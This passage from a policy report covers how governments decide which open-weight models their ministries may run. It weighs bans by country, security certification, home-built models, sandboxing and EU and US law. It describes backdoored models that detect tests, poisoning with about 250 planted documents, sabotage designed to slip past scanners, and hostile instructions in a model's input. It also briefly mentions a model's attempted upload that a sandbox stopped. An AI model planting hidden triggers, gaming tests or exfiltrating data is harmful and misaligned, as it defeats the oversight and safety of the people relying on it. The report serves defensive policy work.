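The number of staff is harder to estimate. One assistant probably needs five to eight people: two to run the servers and install patches, two to fine-tune the model, and the rest to test it and handle security, with enough overlap to cover holidays. This rough estimate assumes office hours. Filling one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks.

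theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, gives open weights a high score for operational control, on the condition that the adopter has the skill to run and maintain them. An adopter that hands the work to a managed service, it warns, reopens the door it had just closed. Partnership with other governments is a better way to save effort. Countries that use the same base could share the 100 hours of reading and the search for hidden triggers, provided they all pin the same files. Each would still have to test its own fine-tune in its own language.

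Even a well-maintained copy of a model falls behind newer ones. Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued for a year, new open models would complete tasks about eight times as long as a copy downloaded at the start can (2^(12/3.9) ≈ 8.4). This is a serious handicap for a coding assistant. It matters less for a model that translates letters, which will translate them as well next year as it does now, although it won't know about laws passed or ministers appointed after its training.

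Attackers can also switch to newer models, so an unpatched engine becomes more dangerous over time. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

Despite these problems, holding a copy of the weights still makes sense. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models at once in June 2026. If Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a ministry with its own copy would still have a working assistant and probably a year or more to find a successor. It can use that time well only if it has kept its fine-tuning data and tests and has already tried them on a base model from a different supplier.

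## How do governments decide which models to allow?

Nobody can prove that a downloaded model has no backdoor, so the government has to decide on other grounds whether the ministry may run its assistant. Governments and their advisers mostly rely on the developer's country, the model's test results, production at home or by allies, or limits on what the model can do once it is running.

### Excluding models by country

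On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order it had signed in July against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the official text, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have, though they can ask for exceptions. The order doesn't cover national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it also doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek.

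DHS banned DeepSeek's weights under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a federal council reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the defence department and the intelligence director's office decide for their own. Some of the evidence may be secret, so another country can't learn much about the weights from the ban.

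Congress has also enacted a provision on the use of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws. A bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, would ban every "foreign adversary" model from federal systems. It had not passed when he welcomed the DHS order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

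Earlier bans had a narrower purpose. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection and leaks. Virginia banned it from state devices and networks the same month, after Texas and New York had taken similar steps, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's app sends what users type to China. Running the weights on domestic servers avoids that problem but does not remove any backdoor they may contain.

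Two American proposals go much further. Booz Allen wants Washington to block Chinese and other "untrusted" models from government and critical infrastructure by default. The 12 recommendations in the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic testing of Chinese models.

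The best argument for exclusion is that a buyer who can't verify a model has to consider its developer's motives. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help with state intelligence work. Fedasiuk (2026) stresses this duty in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* but opposes a blanket ban.

Acting early may also be cheaper. The committees point to Huawei and ZTE, whose telecoms equipment a House committee called a threat in 2012. American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. But models may be easier to replace than telecoms equipment. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to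 six months, while most other uses could switch models almost immediately.

Booz Allen adds that a ban would be reciprocal, since China doesn't allow American models. This trade argument has no bearing on whether Qwen is safe.

The main objection to banning models by country is that it requires a reliable way to tell where a model came from. The DHS order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That would presumably include Rakuten AI 3.0 if Rakuten started from DeepSeek V3, as seems likely. But Rakuten named no base model, so an agency that bought it in good faith would have broken the rule without knowing. The regulations behind the order define a "source" as a supplier "at any tier" (eCFR, the official online edition of US federal rules), so an order can reach a developer several steps up the supply chain, but someone still has to trace that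 chain. It is also unclear whether "implementations" would include a model that learned from DeepSeek's answers but contains none of its weights.

Fedasiuk warns that a broader ban could cover too much, including thousands of derivative models made by people with no connection to Chinese security services, such as the UAE's K2 Think and some versions of Singapore's SEA-LION. Fedasiuk also thinks a general ban would be unenforceable, because dozens of mirror sites host copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

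Banning government use of a model also doesn't stop criminals from using it. The committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and a ban on DeepSeek in South Korean ministries would not have prevented that.

Governments outside the United States face a harder choice, because some of them also distrust American suppliers. The national projects in the *Sovereign AI Index* named 36 base models in January 2026. Banning Chinese models would have removed five of them. Banning both Chinese and American models would have removed 28, leaving seven from Mistral and one other. A state that banned both would in practice depend on Mistral, a French company, unless it trained its own model.

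Other countries also cannot treat American exclusions as a neutral guide to which models are safe. In February and March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called the record offered to justify these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

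### Admitting models by test

According to Booz Allen, China already requires its internet regulator to approve every generative AI service that people there can use, and the regulator has approved no leading American model. Any certificate covers only what the certifying body chose to test. The Chinese regulator cares a great deal about political content, so its approval is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

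Fedasiuk proposes a security certificate for models that would work like the mark Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, puts on electrical goods. The US standards agency, NIST, was already fast-tracking a standard test of model integrity when the article appeared in April 2026. Fedasiuk also wants the Commerce Department to require model hubs to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. Under the proposal, American cloud companies could distribute only models that met a minimum score on safety tests, such as resistance to jailbreaks.

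This policy is attractive because it judges the model itself and rewards improvement. Fedasiuk expected a minimum score to exclude many Chinese models, and cited DeepSeek-R1's poor results. Three months later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models it tested. A threshold might now admit that model and exclude a Western one, which is how a fair test should work. A ban by country would also have excluded Kimi K2.5, whose code had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's own test.

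| Claim about a model | What a test can certify |
|---|---|
| Its files run no code when loaded | Yes, for the exact files examined |
| It resists jailbreaks and hijacking | Yes, against the attacks tried |
| Its code is equally secure for different clients | Within a margin of error, for the clients and tasks tried |
| It has no hidden trigger | No |
| A fine-tune or quantised copy of it is just as good | No, each copy needs its own test |

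The comparison with electrical goods fails for hidden triggers, because software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut the pollution. A developer who knows the certification questions could likewise train a model to do well on them, so the certifying body would have to keep some of its tests private. Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, and aims only to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers.

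The cost of retesting is the more practical objection. A new version, a new chat template or a four-bit copy has a different hash from the model that passed, so it would need its own test. The ministry's own assistant is a quantised fine-tune of a Llama model, and a certificate for the Llama model would not cover the fine-tuning or the quantisation. Few volunteers who fine-tune models could pay for a test, so a strict rule would push ministries towards models from large companies.

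Somebody also has to be responsible when a certified model goes wrong. In July 2025 the security company Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file. About 1.5 million such files were in common use. Fedasiuk says the model hub Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security problem. No regulatory framework made the poisoner or the hub liable. Fedasiuk wants Congress to extend software liability to model distributors, but does not say what a hub would have to check.

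Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access for every model depend on tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. Those tests mostly measure the harm a model could do to the public. A model could pass all of them and still write worse code for one ministry than for another, so a government that adopted this plan would need separate integrity tests.

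A government would also need testers it trusts. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to another article in Just Security, but other governments may doubt that a US agency is neutral. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States share evaluations and security standards with European and other democratic allies. A ministry in Nairobi might find a joint result more convincing than one from the United States alone, especially if the same testers had also examined a US model such as Llama.

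### Building at home or with allies

South Korea pays companies to train models from newly initialised weights, and the House committees want an American initiative to build open-weight models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Two senior House Republicans then urged President Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

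One argument for a home-built model is that a government that pays for a training run can demand the data, code and checkpoints. With those records, it could investigate a suspicion about the model as quickly as Upstage answered one. A domestic developer is also subject to domestic courts, while a volunteer on a model hub usually isn't.

Training a model instead of downloading one is expensive. A training run like the larger Apertus model's would take about ten million chip-hours, or roughly $25 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed runs. The result would still be weaker than the best models available for download. Even the highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed.

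Using an ally's model is cheaper but makes a government dependent on another country again. Fedasiuk describes an American programme to export complete packages of AI technology to partner countries, financed through the World Bank and other lenders. Part of the programme would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the package. A government that joined would get better models under a local company's name, but would depend even more on the United States.

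A model trained domestically can also be poisoned in most of the same ways as a foreign one. The domestic team collects text from the same web as everyone else, and in experiments 250 planted documents were enough to give models a crude backdoor. The team installs the same public software packages, which attackers compromised repeatedly in 2026. An employee could tamper with the model, and a small team may have nobody free to check that person's work. If the team trains on text written by a foreign model, as many teams do, its own model may pick up some of the foreign model's habits.

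A national model may also get less scrutiny. Cohere's testers came across Qwen's attempted upload in a model that people had downloaded more than three million times. Far fewer companies would test a national model with a few thousand users. An audit office might also reasonably hesitate to rely on a model trained by the government it audits.

### Limiting what a bad model can do

Cohere's sandbox stopped that upload without anybody knowing beforehand whether the cause was a backdoor, bad behavior learned in training or hostile instructions in the model's input. The great advantage of ordinary security engineering over the other policies is that it works regardless of the cause or the supplier.

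The hypothetical ministry would do best to run two separate copies of its assistant, one for drafting and one for code. The drafting copy could read only the folders a task needs and could not send email. The coding copy could propose changes to a program but not approve or install them. With this separation, hostile instructions in a letter from the public couldn't reach the ministry's software through the assistant.

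Neither copy should be able to open a connection to the outside. Programmers will complain, because code often depends on packages from the internet. The ministry can keep an internal store of approved packages for the coding copy. Staff would bring in updates by hand after checking their hashes.

Next comes the code itself. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 functions a month and 20 of them contain a serious hole. If a scanner catches 80% of the holes and a human reviewer half of the rest, two get through:

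1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 2

These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the security holes are ordinary mistakes. A saboteur could run popular scanners in advance and train the model to write only holes that those scanners miss. The scanner would then catch nothing, and ten holes would get through. So the ministry should use at least one scanner that the developer couldn't have tested against, and shouldn't have the code reviewed by another model built on the same base model.

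The ministry should also keep a second model from a different supplier ready as a replacement, one that staff have already fine-tuned and tested. DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for its hardest case suggests how long the delay could be without one. Besides its security value, a replacement would help if the supplier stopped releasing new models openly. Fedasiuk argues in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

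These restrictions make the assistant less useful, because an agent that can send email, book meetings and install software saves more time than one that can only suggest actions. The ministry has to decide which of those powers are worth the risk, and it can grant them one at a time.

Security engineering protects least against bad advice. If the copy of the model used for drafting slants its briefings, it opens no connection and sets off no scanner, because it is acting within its permissions. Staff can catch some of this by asking the same question with the countries' names swapped, by having an official list the options before reading the model's draft, or by comparing drafts from two models with different suppliers. But models are trained on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output, so two drafts can agree because they share a slant. For advice that matters, an official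 who knows the subject still has to write the options.

### What the law requires

European law now imposes some duties that bear on integrity, though many of them do not apply to open-weight models. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

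If a company sells the ministry an assistant that contains Qwen, the company is the manufacturer and these duties fall on it, wherever Qwen came from. But the duties start only when an attacker has used a flaw. A researcher's discovery of a dormant backdoor doesn't start the 24-hour reporting deadline, and a developer who planted one is unlikely to report it. The Act also defines software as computer code, so lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights counts as software by itself.

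Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the components they take from others, repair flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components. If a company builds a product on K2 Think, the bill has to list K2 Think but not Qwen, which is one level further down.

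The Act exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a fine-tune has no duties under it. A hub doesn't become a supplier merely by hosting the file. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use, such as Apache, are classed as stewards. From December 2027 they will have to maintain a security policy and report some exploited flaws, but they can't be fined. A developer that gives away weights in order to sell cloud services is a harder case, because the Act treats some free software as commercial if its supplier makes money from it indirectly. A ministry that adapts a model only for its own use doesn't count as a manufacturer.

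The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Since August 2, 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, including where the training data came from, and give information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. The Act waives both duties for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, so these duties don't help the ministry vet those models. Their developers still have to publish a summary of their training data and a copyright policy. The summary may name the main sources, but it won't show whether a few hundred pages were poisoned.

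The waiver ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six. For the larger Apertus model, with about 70 billion parameters, that gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

so it falls below the line. Developers above it have to test their models against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from tampering and theft.

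The licence also affects how much documentation a developer must provide. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free and open if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold would probably fail this test, so Meta would have to give European adopters more documentation than a developer who used Apache 2.0. Most people who fine-tune a model don't take on a developer's duties, because the guidelines normally impose these only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Fine-tuning on 40,000 letters uses a few millionths of that computation.

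One article of the AI Act explicitly requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide asylum claims or welfare benefits, to take suitable measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for most such systems. A drafting assistant wouldn't usually count as high-risk.

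American procurement rules require some of the same information for a different reason. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply model, system or data cards and a way for users to send feedback, and agencies can also ask about training and test results. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* gives March 11, 2026, as the deadline for adding these requirements to contracts and procurement policies. The documents could help a buyer trace a model's history, but the guidance excludes open-source models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A ministry elsewhere that copied the rule would have the same gap. If it downloads a model for free, it has no vendor to ask, so it can demand such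 documents only by paying someone to supply the model and making the documents a condition of the contract.
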